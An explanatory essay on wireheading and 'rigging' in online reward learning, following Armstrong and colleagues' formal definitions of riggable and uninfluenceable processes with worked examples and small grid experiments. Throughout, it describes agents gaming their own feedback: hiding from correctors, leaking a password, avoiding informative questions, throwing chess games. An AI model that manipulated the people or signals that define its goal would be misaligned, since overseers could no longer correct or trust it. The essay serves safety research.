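# When an agent's control over its own feedback counts as wireheading

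## What are wireheading and learned rewards?

In artificial intelligence research, wireheading means taking control of how a goal is measured instead of pursuing the goal. A pupil who writes a better grade into the teacher's mark book does something similar. Any machine that works towards a score might wirehead, because if it can reach whatever produces the score, it may be able to raise the score without doing the work. Many systems now learn their goal from people, by collecting judgements or asking questions, and these systems may be able to influence the people too. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used "rigging" for cases in which a machine steers the process it is meant to learn from, and argued that rigging is a form of wireheading.

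### A robot and a kitchen table

The argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries things out, receives a number for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. For example, a household robot whose job is to clean the kitchen table is an *agent*. Each thing it does, such as lifting a plate or wiping, is an *action*. After each action it receives an *observation*, here a picture from its camera. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the robot's *history*, and a *complete history* runs to the end of the job. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given its history. A crude policy would be "wipe wherever the last picture shows crumbs".

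The *environment* is everything outside the robot that affects what it will observe next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines an environment purely by the probability of each observation, given any history and next action. The environment includes the table and the people who eat at it. If one of those people tells the robot that it missed a spot, the robot receives the remark as an observation like any other.

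A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to a history to measure how good it is. Textbook reinforcement learning usually gives a reward at every step and adds the rewards up. Armstrong and his co-authors assign one number to the complete history, which makes their results easier to see and changes nothing of substance. In either form, the function uses only what the robot did and observed, so the state of the table affects the reward only through the pictures.

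Once a designer has supplied a reward function, the robot learns by trial and error. It acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the expected reward. Nobody has to explain how to grip a plate. But the robot will get good at whatever the function rewards, so the choice of function matters a great deal.

### From written rewards to learned ones

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to write a suitable function that works from the robot's sensors. According to Armstrong and colleagues, designers in practice start with a simple stand-in that seems to encourage the right behaviour. They run the agent and find that it scores well through behaviour nobody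 intended, so they add a requirement to the function and run the agent again.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a hypothetical office cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, cover messes with material it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. The paper calls this reward hacking (getting high observed reward without doing what the designers wanted) and describes it as a generalisation of the wireheading problem. The first two behaviours spoil the robot's own view of the floor, while hiding keeps away the people who would have corrected its idea of what a mess is.

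Designers therefore turned to learning the reward function from people, who can often recognise a clean table without being able to define one. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a reward. The larger the gap between the two rewards, the higher the predicted probability that the person will pick the clip with the higher reward, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The agent trains on the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that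 movement by hand.

A designer can finish the reward learning before the robot starts acting. The family looks through several hundred clips of table-cleaning, software fits a reward function to their choices, and the designer freezes the function. The robot may still find a flaw in it; for example, throwing a tablecloth over the crumbs might score well. But the robot's actions can't change the clips, the family's choices or the function itself.

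Christiano and colleagues trained the agent and the reward function at the same time. Human judges saw new clips of the agent's behaviour, their answers changed the reward function, and the agent continued training on the changed function. This improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned function. When the agent uses the tablecloth trick, for example, a judge sees a clip of it and marks it down.

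The drawback is that the family's answers now depend partly on what the robot does. Armstrong and colleagues point out that when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, human feedback becomes an optimisation target. Suppose that the robot asks each evening whether the table is clean enough, and that the answer settles how much cleaning counts as good. The robot can get a high reward by cleaning well, but also by asking the least fussy member of the household or by asking when the light is poor. Neither trick would increase its reward if the reward function were frozen.

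This requires an agent that plans that far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its actions, the feedback and the final reward are related, and that chooses its policy accordingly. The training method of Christiano and colleagues requires less of the agent. It trains the policy to score well on the current reward function, with no term that rewards the agent for changing the next one. An agent may therefore be able to influence its feedback but never exploit that ability, and experiments are needed to find out what trained systems do in that position.

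### Rats with a lever

The best-known case of an animal controlling its own feedback began in 1953, when the psychologist James Olds came to McGill University in Montreal to study the reticular system, a part of the brain that governs sleep and waking. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the laboratory, taught him how to implant electrodes. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's own account of the experiment. Olds put a rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. One rat, whose electrode had missed its target, kept coming back to that corner.

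At first Olds took this for curiosity. Then he found that he could lead the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in a chosen direction. He withheld food from it for 24 hours and placed it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends and the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

Up to this point the experimenter controlled the button, and the rat did what the experimenter rewarded, as the kitchen robot's designer would hope of the robot. The experimenter then gave the rat a lever that switched on the current. The first rat to get one learned to use it in two to five minutes, then stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner (1954) announced the finding in *Positive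 reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports later measurements of how strong the effect could be. A rat in a box with a pedal that delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the first-hour count rose to 200 or more, and it reached 7,000 with the electrode in the most effective region. To reach the next pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave them painful foot shocks, and they tolerated far more pain than hungry rats did for food. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. But the effect depended on where the electrode was, and rats with electrodes in parts of the forebrain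 slowed down considerably once they could stimulate themselves around the clock.

The word "wirehead" came later, from stories that Larry Niven published from 1969 on. In them, a wirehead is a person with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads tend to die because they stop looking after themselves. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the word, but they usually cite the rat experiments rather than Niven, as *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) does.

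It is not clear that the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Olds and others first thought that the current gave pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward*, a later paper on the brain systems involved, lists observations that led to another view. The same stimulation makes animals move about, sniff, and work harder for other rewards, which looks more like an urge to seek than like contentment. The comparison with machines doesn't depend on which view is right, because it concerns how the rats got their reward. An animal normally has to find food to get the reward, and the lever let the rats get it without food. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the rat pressing a bar to increase its reward with a reinforcement learning agent, which may also have an action that increases the reward it observes. He adds that the analogy is less exact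 for agents without a reward signal. An agent that learns its reward function from people does have a reward, but people's answers come between its actions and that reward, so it is harder to identify what corresponds to the wire in the rat's brain.

### The password bot

Armstrong's example is a bot that runs an internet forum with secret sections. The bot earns reward for granting access to users who have the right to enter these sections, which means they know the password, "Fidelio". Suppose the forum has a hundred users, ten of them know the password, and the bot gets one point for each rightful user it lets in.

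In the simplest version, the bot can only check what users type when they arrive. If a user types "Fidelio", the bot lets them in. It can earn at most ten points, and it has to wait for them.

If the bot can also send one fixed message asking for the password, it can seek users out and will probably find the ten sooner. The message affects what people type, and therefore what the bot observes, but not who knows the password. The bot is collecting evidence about a fact that was already settled, so it can still earn at most ten points.

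Finally, if the bot can send any message, it could keep asking politely. But it could also tell all hundred users that the password is "Fidelio", wait for them to type it, and admit everyone, for a hundred points. Each admission is correct by the letter of the rule, since every user knows the password by the time the bot opens the door.

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, shows how little has changed. For a single user, an arrow runs from "knows the password" to "types the password", and the bot goes by what the user types. Letting the bot ask for the password adds an arrow from its message to "types the password". Letting it send any message adds one more, from its message to "knows the password". The password, the check and the rule for handing out points are the same as before, but the bot can now influence the fact it is meant to check, and that fact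 determines whether letting the user in earns points. Armstrong and colleagues cite the example to show that a small change to the environment can make a learning process open to manipulation. Armstrong calls such a process riggable, meaning that its expected result depends on the agent's policy.

One could reasonably blame the forum's owners, who wanted to admit the people they had authorised but wrote the rule as "people who know the password", which is a poor substitute once passwords can spread. Majha and colleagues describe a program that was meant to play a boat race but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward instead of heading for the finishing line. They call this specification gaming, the exploitation of flaws in the design of a reward function, and distinguish it from wireheading, in which an agent corrupts its own internal structure. The password bot does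 not corrupt its internal structure, because its memory, code and reward rule are all as the owners left them.

But the password was supposed to carry information from the owners to the bot about whom to let in, and once the bot has sent it to all hundred users, it carries none. The bot has itself determined the information it was supposed to receive from them, and its reward now follows from its own message about as directly as the rat's followed from the lever. Is the bot wireheading, or is it only doing a badly specified job?

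## What does it mean to rig a learning process?

Whether the password bot is wireheading depends on what it did to the information its owners wanted it to have. Armstrong had worked on this kind of question for several years. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), he looked for agents that could select their own values without manipulating the selection. In February 2018, in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, he still called riggable learning processes "biased". By April he had changed the word because "bias" already had too many other meanings.

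Designers can easily create a riggable process without noticing. In *Reward function learning* (2018), Armstrong imagines telling an agent to look up what is right on a list whenever it doesn't know. An agent that can only read the list has to learn what is right from it, but an agent that can also write on the list can follow the same instruction and decide for itself what is right. A list that is read-only today may become writable once the agent is more capable, even if the instruction doesn't change.

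### What the agent maximises

Armstrong and colleagues' 2020 framework uses a set of candidate reward functions. Each candidate $R$ gives a complete history $h$ a score, $R(h)$. Once the history is complete, the learning process assigns each candidate a probability of being the right one, $P(R \mid h)$. For the kitchen robot, one candidate might reward a table without crumbs, and another a table that is also free of germs. If the owner complains about germs during the history, the learning process would put more probability on the second candidate.

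Under this very broad definition, any rule that turns complete histories into probabilities counts as a learning process, even one where the agent writes down a goal and then adopts it. In a footnote to *Learning and manipulating learning*, his 2020 introduction to the paper, Armstrong concedes that it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for the well-behaved cases. He kept the broad usage because people ordinarily describe "ask your programmer" as a way of learning, even though that process is very riggable.

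The agent doesn't know for certain which environment it is in, but it has a prior, which is a probability for each environment that it considers possible. The prior and a policy $\pi$ together determine how probable each complete history is, $P(h \mid \pi)$. The value of the policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

For each complete history that the policy might produce, this formula averages the candidates' scores for that history, using the weights that the learning process assigns to the candidates at the end of it. It then averages the results across all histories, weighting each history by its probability under the policy.

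The inner sum uses the history twice, as what the candidates score and as the evidence that determines which candidate's score counts. An agent can therefore increase its value either by scoring well under a given candidate or by producing a history that selects a candidate that gives higher scores.

The inner sum is a single number for each complete history, so it is itself a reward function. Armstrong and colleagues write it with the Greek letter rho, their symbol for the learning process:

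$$R^{\rho}(h) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The value of a policy is the expected value of this composite function, so an agent that learns its goal while acting will behave exactly like an agent that had the fixed goal $R^{\rho}$ from the start. One consequence, given in a footnote to the paper, is that nobody can tell from $R^{\rho}$ alone whether the learning process behind it is riggable. The same behaviour could come from an agent that rigs its learning or from one with a peculiar fixed goal, and to tell them apart you need to know what learning process the designers set up. This matters for the password bot because "one point for every admitted user who knows the password" looks like an ordinary fixed goal.

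A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested that the agent judge its history by its best estimate of the function at the time, rather than judge all of it by the function it ends up with. Christiano and colleagues do roughly this. The commenter thought such an agent could be safe even with a biased learning process, but Armstrong replied that the estimate would still depend on the agent's own actions.

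*Reward function learning* illustrates the alternatives with a household robot that has two pizzas to cook and one mud splatter to wash. The cooking reward function gives 0.5 points per pizza, the washing reward function gives 0.5 points for the splatter, and both deduct 0.05 points for every turn before the robot switches itself off. One lever sets the robot's goal to cooking and another sets it to washing. Until the robot moves a lever, each goal has a probability of one half.

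Suppose first that the robot judges rewards by its current estimate of its goal, and that the cooking lever is in the room with the pizzas and the washing lever is in the room with the mud. The robot starts out planning to do both jobs, for an expected 0.6 points. But once it has cooked, its goal is cooking alone, so it switches itself off, having earned only 0.45 by its original estimate. Its earlier self would have had a reason to prevent this. Now suppose the robot instead counts each reward by the estimate it holds when the reward arrives. Armstrong finds it hard to call the resulting behavior learning, because the robot sets its goal to cooking, cooks, sets its goal to washing and washes, for a total of 1.05.

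With the value formula above and the levers at opposite ends of the house, the robot's plans are at least consistent over time. Its best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever, push it and switch off, which earns 0.8 points. The walk serves only to justify the cooking the robot has already done. A designer might well prefer an inconsistent robot to this one, but Armstrong's results concern agents that judge their actions by the function they finally learn.

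### An average that the agent can't move

To define rigging, Armstrong and colleagues first average the candidates themselves. Reward functions assign numbers, so one can add half of one function to half of another and get a new function. Let $e(h)$ be the average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities after the complete history $h$. A learning process is unriggable if, for every partial history $h_m$ that the agent might have reached, the sum

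$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In other words, wherever the agent currently stands, nothing it might do from then on changes which reward function it will learn on average. If some policy does change the average, the process is riggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a tossed coin that the agent hasn't seen. The agent should pursue goal H if the coin landed heads and goal T if it landed tails. If the agent looks at the coin, it will become certain of its goal, with an even chance of either. Otherwise it will stay undecided. In both cases the average goal is half H plus half T. Looking changes only the agent's remaining uncertainty (the variance is 0 after looking and 1/4 without looking), so the process is unriggable.

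The process is riggable if the agent can pick up the coin and set it down with either side showing. The average becomes all H if the agent leaves heads showing and all T if it leaves tails showing, so the agent can choose its goal by handling the coin.

The version with handling can still look like learning. The agent starts with a prior probability of one half for heads, observes the coin, and updates its probability to match. Its update rule gives correct predictions about what the coin will show later. The problem is that the agent can predict which way its own opinion will move.

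A rigged learning process violates a principle that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the expected probability after seeing the evidence must equal the probability beforehand. Suppose a physician puts the chance of an infection at 30% and orders a test. A positive result, which has a 40% chance, would raise her estimate to 60%, and a negative result would lower it to 10%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 30%. If she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should have had a higher estimate already. Yudkowsky's own example is the witch trials. If an accused woman fled, that was taken as proof of her guilt, and so was staying, because the devil had supposedly detained her. Suspicion rose whatever she did, so her behaviour wasn't evidence.

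An unriggable process obeys the same law, with reward functions in place of probabilities. Whatever the agent does next, its average reward function after the next observation will, on average, equal its current one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

In the second part of *Reward function learning*, Armstrong requires that an unriggable process's estimate of the goal neither drift predictably nor depend on the agent's policy. The second requirement rules out processes that avoid drift by taking the agent's plans into account. For example, if the agent plans to set the coin to heads, such a process could assign goal H a probability of 1 from the start. The estimate would then never drift predictably, but the agent could choose its goal by choosing its plan. Armstrong points out that for a process like the one with the coin, a designer can't meet both requirements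 without changing which goals follow from which complete histories.

Rigging can be harder to spot than it is with the coin. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the old riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI system has to give people what they prefer, but it doesn't know whether that is cake or death. It could write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to provide, and take the writing as the truth, which is the same as setting the coin. It could also work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, ask that guard and adopt the answer. Or it could immediately ask one guard at random and adopt the answer.

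Most people would probably choose the careful method, but it is riggable. Suppose "sure" means 99% confident, and the system is already 98% confident that the red guard tells the truth. It expects him to say "cake", but death would be much easier to provide. If it investigates further, its confidence may reach 99%, and it would then have to provide cake, so it does better by not investigating. A more powerful system could force the red guard to say "death". It would have time to do this, because it doesn't have to adopt an answer until its confidence reaches 99%.

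A learning process can be unriggable and still teach the agent the wrong thing. If the system has to ask a guard at random right away, it can't push the answer in either direction, though half the time the answer will be a lie. If the guard says "cake", then either he is truthful and people want cake, or he is a liar and people want death. The answer rules out the other two combinations, but the system has only learned how the guard's honesty relates to what people want, and the designers wanted it to learn the preference itself.

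The same description fits the password bot. For each user, one candidate reward function gives a point for admitting that user, and the other gives nothing. If the bot only asks for the password, it will learn the first function for about a tenth of the users. If it gives the password away, it will learn the first function for all of them. The bot's choice of message can therefore raise the average learned reward for admitting a user from about a tenth of a point to one, so the process is riggable.

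### Asking the right parent

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks a parent. The parents always give a definite answer, and the child adopts the first answer it gets as its goal. The child's only action is to ask the mother or the father. Armstrong and colleagues assume that succeeding in banking is easier, which they simplify by having the banker function give 10 points whatever happens and the doctor function give 1.

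Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If it asks the mother, it will learn the banker function, and if it asks the father, it will learn the doctor function. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its goal. It asks the mother because that leads to a reward of 10 rather than 1. The child's rule doesn't look dishonest, since the child asks a parent a sincere question and does what the parent recommends.

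If the child thought all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely, the same rule would be unriggable. Whichever parent it asked, it would expect to learn half of the banker function plus half of the doctor function. Whether a process is riggable therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about the world as well as on the rule. Armstrong made this point in 2018 about a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant for instructions. The process is unriggable until the robot learns what the adult will say. I think this is one of the more worrying features of the definition, because a designer could check a learning process, find it unriggable, and have it become riggable later just because the agent got to know its users.

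So far, the child's choice has not reduced its reward. Armstrong and colleagues now add a one-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to be right.

| The child asks | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function it learns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because it compares 9 points on the banker scale with 1 point on the doctor scale. The lever robot also chooses an option that is worse under both functions. If it had switched itself off right after cooking, it would have scored 0.95 instead of 0.8 under the cooking function, and -0.05 instead of -0.2 under the washing function. But the learning process would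 then have left it undecided between the two functions, for a value of only 0.45.

Comparing a point of banking with a point of doctoring doesn't seem meaningful to me, but this is a problem for the agent and not for the argument. The value formula adds up scores from all the candidates, so it treats their units as equal whether or not anyone intended this. If the designer had given the doctor function 100 points instead of 1, the child would have asked the father. The choice of units does no harm when a reward function is fixed in advance, because multiplying every score by 100 leaves the best policy the same, but it influences which goal the agent will adopt when the agent can rig its learning.

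### The sacrifice theorem

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. The child's policy of asking the mother, in the version with the charge, is an example. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the agent's optimal policy never does this if the process is unriggable, because such a process leaves the same mixture of candidates on average, whatever the agent does. If another policy does better under every candidate, it also does better under any mixture of them, so the agent would have chosen that policy instead.

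They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and leaves the rest of the process alone, so a history that pointed to the old function now points to its replacement. The relabelling is affine if it preserves mixtures, so that 30% of one function plus 70% of another becomes 30% of the first one's replacement plus 70% of the second's.

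In the child example, the learning process is riggable even without the penalty for asking the mother, but the child sacrifices nothing, because each function gives the same score whichever parent the child asks. Subtracting a point from both functions for asking the mother is an affine relabelling. It doesn't change the parents, their answers or the rule for adopting an answer, but it is enough to make the child act against both of its possible goals.

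The general proof is similar but uses more artificial functions. It finds the last point in the interaction at which two actions, A and B, lead to different functions on average. It then replaces all the candidates with functions that depend only on which of these two actions the agent took at that point, and that all rate A one point below B. It chooses these functions so that, on average, an agent that takes A learns a function that gives it 1 point and an agent that takes B learns one that gives it 0. The agent therefore takes A, although every function it could learn rates B higher.

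So the theorem shows only that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent throw reward away. The relabelling in the proof has little to do with any goal that a designer would write down. With the actual reward functions, the agent may rig its learning without losing any reward, as the child does when there is no charge, or may find that rigging isn't worth the effort. A designer can conclude that a riggable learning rule offers no protection by itself. Whether the agent will waste reward depends on the numbers in the reward functions, which the designer of a system that learns its goal doesn't know in advance.

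The theorem rules out policies that are certain to be worse under every candidate, but an agent with an unriggable process may still choose a policy that is worse *on average* under every candidate. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* explains why this can be sensible. Suppose two goals are equally likely to be right, and the agent can find out which one is and then pursue it. Doing so gains 1 point under the right goal and loses 2 points under the other. Under either goal, the agent expects to lose half a point compared with doing nothing, since half the time it will be pursuing the other goal. It should go ahead anyway, because the losses occur only under the goal that turned out to be wrong.

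### Two experiments on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the career example. The agent moves on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting square, and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. The money is worth 10 points under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 point under the doctor function, and both functions deduct 0.1 points per turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

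The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it gets determines its goal. In this version, it can also go straight for the money or the stethoscope. If it does so without asking anyone, the learning process assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

The experiment used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation and corrects the estimates as it goes along. A situation was one of the twelve squares combined with one of three states of belief (banker, doctor or undecided), which makes 36 in all. The results were averaged over 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The experiment compared this standard agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. The mother's answer counted as the correct one.

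Q-learning doesn't work for every agent that can rig its learning. Armstrong pointed out in 2018 that the lever robot can't learn this way, since the reward for cooking a pizza depends on which lever it pushes afterwards. This problem doesn't come up on the grid, because the two functions differ only on the last step of an episode, and by then the agent's goal is settled.

In one experiment the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The comparison agent learns to go directly north to the money, for 10 - 0.1 = 9.9 points. The standard agent also ends up at the money, but first it walks two squares east to ask the mother and then walks back. This takes five turns instead of one, so it gets 9.5 points. It makes the detour even though its training has made her answer entirely predictable, because the learning process only counts an answer that is in the history. If the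 agent skipped the question, its goal would remain half banker and half doctor, and the money would be worth 5 points to it instead of 10.

The agent loses only 0.4 points by asking this pointless question, and it still pursues the goal defined as correct. But it sacrifices reward with certainty, because going straight to the money would have earned more under both the banker function (9.9 against 9.5) and the doctor function (-0.1 against -0.5).

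In the other experiment, both parents always say "doctor", so the agent can't change the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The comparison agent goes south to the stethoscope and gets 0.9. The standard agent would get 0.7 by asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope, but it asks neither parent. Without an answer, it remains undecided about its goal, and half of the 10 points for the money is worth far more to it than the stethoscope. So it goes north to the money, for a nominal value of 4.9. Under the goal that either parent would have given it, its true reward is -0.1.

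This second result seems more serious to me. The agent only avoided a conversation, without lying to or pressuring anyone, and as a result it pursues the wrong goal when it could have found out in a single step that the goal was wrong. Its estimate of its own performance is also misleading, so anyone who compared the two agents by their learned values, 4.9 and 0.9, would pick the wrong one.

These experiments are too small to support broad conclusions. All of these values can be worked out by hand, and the agents were almost certain to find the best route on a grid of twelve squares. The experiments add to the theory by showing that an agent can rig its learning process without understanding that it is doing so. Trial and error was enough to produce both behaviours, given a rule that let the agent's actions determine its goal and enough practice to find out where each action led. The experiments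 don't show how often larger systems get that much practice at influencing the people who teach them.

The experiments also depend on treating an agent that has asked nobody as undecided. This is the most obvious default, as the authors say, but it directly causes the agent's refusal to ask. If the learning process had assigned the doctor function to any agent that didn't ask, the agent would have had nothing to gain by avoiding its parents. A designer could fix this grid quickly, but choosing a safe default would be much harder for a system that can ask thousands of questions and has some idea how people will answer each one.

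Outside such examples, most learning processes are probably riggable. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and they could not correct the goal while the agent is running. In 2018 Armstrong thought a little rigging might be worth accepting in exchange for other good qualities, and suggested research on how to measure and control it. Two years later, he and his co-authors still listed as an open question whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to specify and modify.

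## Can an agent manipulate its learning without shifting it on average?

If a learning process is unriggable, the agent can't change which reward function it will learn on average. It may still be able to manipulate the process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white, and its reward function gives 1 point if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black, and its reward function gives 1 point whenever the white function would give 0, which happens if black wins or the game is a draw.

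But before the toss, the agent may invert the rule that links the coin to the reward function. The coin still decides which side the agent plays, but heads now gives it the black function and tails the white one. If the agent inverts the rule and then plays white, it earns its point when white fails to win.

Inverting the rule doesn't shift the average. The coin is fair, so the agent has an even chance of learning each function whether it inverts the rule or not, and nothing it does after the toss changes the function. The process is therefore unriggable. But the agent gains a lot by inverting, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games against a serious opponent, ignoring draws, then leaving the rule alone is worth half a point, while inverting it is worth nearly a full point, since the agent can give its pieces away.

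The definition of rigging depends only on how often the agent ends up with each function. The agent has instead changed which function it has when it plays white and which when it plays black, and this alone turned the task into its opposite.

### Learning a fact that the agent can't change

To exclude this kind of manipulation, a designer needs a stricter condition. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, proposes that the outcome of learning should depend only on some fact about the outside world that the agent has no control over. The 2020 paper makes this precise by attaching reward functions to environments. Let $\mu$ be an environment, and let $\eta(R \mid \mu)$ be the probability that $R$ is the right reward function if the agent is in that environment. One can think of $\eta$ as a table with a row for each environment. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is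 a fixed table such that, for every candidate $R$ and every complete history $h$,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h)\, \eta(R \mid \mu)$$

Here $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent should assign to environment $\mu$ after seeing the history $h$, calculated from its prior with Bayes' rule. The history affects the result only through this term, as evidence about which environment the agent is probably in. The agent can learn more or less about its environment, but it can't change the table or which row it is in.

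Take the child who adopts the first career advice it gets from a parent. Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. There are then two environments, one where both parents say "banker" and one where both say "doctor". The table assigns the banker function to the first and the doctor function to the second. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer reveals the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable.

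Now suppose the parents decide independently, so all four combinations of answers are equally likely. As in the previous section, the process is unriggable, but it is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They assume a suitable table exists and consider its row for the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in this environment, where the parents disagree, or in the one where both parents say "banker". The child is now certain of the banker function, so it gives that function a probability of 1. According to the formula, this probability is the average of the table's entries for the two environments. Neither entry can be greater than 1, so both must equal 1, and the table must assign the banker function to the environment where the parents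 disagree.

If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", then by the same reasoning the table must give the doctor function probability 1 in that environment. Two functions can't both have probability 1 in the same row, so no such table exists.

When the parents disagree, the child does choose its career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother makes it a banker in one of the two environments with disagreement and a doctor in the other, and because these are equally likely, the effects cancel out. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compares Armstrong's definitions with those of another research group. In a comment on it, Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with treatment effects in statistics. A drug that adds a year to the lives of half the patients and takes a year from the other half has an average effect of zero, although it affects everyone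 who takes it. Unriggability is like requiring the agent's behaviour to have zero effect on its goal on average, while uninfluenceability is like requiring zero effect in each individual case.

An agent may use this freedom to save time. In the example from *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the agent can wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or pick one at random. Either way, each function comes up half the time. If the learning process accepts either method, it is unriggable, and an agent with a slow human has a reason to pick at random and start sooner. If the process accepts only the human's answer, it is uninfluenceable, and the agent learns nothing about its goal by picking at random.

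### How close are the two conditions?

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The physician in the previous section couldn't expect a test to raise her estimate on average, and in the same way the agent can't expect its next observations to make any environment more probable on average. If $h_m$ is the history so far, it follows that

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h_m)\, \eta(R \mid \mu)$$

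The left side is the expected probability of $R$ at the end of the interaction if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The right side doesn't contain $\pi$, so the expected probability is the same for every policy.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable, as both the chess player and the child with independent parents show, but this depends on a coincidence. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows this with the career example. The probability that the mother will say "banker" is the probability that both parents would say it plus the probability that only she would. The father's probability is the probability that both would say it plus the probability that only he would. The process is therefore unriggable only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only if the parents can never disagree.

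Extra information will usually upset this balance, as it does for the robot that finds out what an adult will say. For example, a child that reads in its mother's diary that she favours banking can steer its own learning by choosing which parent to ask. (Strictly speaking, if the diary was there to be found, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every partial history the child might reach.) If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would learn as much from the diary about the father's answer as about the mother's, and would still gain nothing by choosing between them.

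The learning process in the chess example is also unriggable only while the agent considers heads and tails equally likely. If the agent learned before the toss that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, it could lower the probability of the white function from 60% to 40% by inverting the rule, so the process would be riggable.

### An equivalent process that can't be influenced

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments and a different prior, that gives each possible observation the same probability after any history and action. The two processes also give the same average of the candidate reward functions after any complete history. An agent's value formula uses only these probabilities and averages, so the best policy is the same for both processes.

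In the career example, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* constructs such a process by adding a ghost. The ghost has its own opinion about the child's career, and it answers through whichever parent the child asks. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold. The child will hear "banker" or "doctor" exactly as often as it did from its independent parents, so it can't tell the difference. But the process is now uninfluenceable, because the ghost's opinion determines the answer whichever parent the child asks, and the child doesn't control that opinion.

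The general proof uses no ghosts, and the table it produces can look very odd. With independent parents, the proof keeps the four original environments and fills in the table as follows.

| The mother would say | The father would say | Right reward function |
|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor |
| banker | doctor | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor |
| doctor | banker | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor |
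| doctor | doctor | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker |

The table starts from the average before anyone has spoken, which is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Hearing "banker" shifts this average by half the banker function minus half the doctor function, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. For each environment, the table adds the shifts that both parents' answers would cause, even though the child will hear only one of them. If both would say "banker", adding both shifts gives the mixture in the first row, and if the parents disagree, the shifts cancel.

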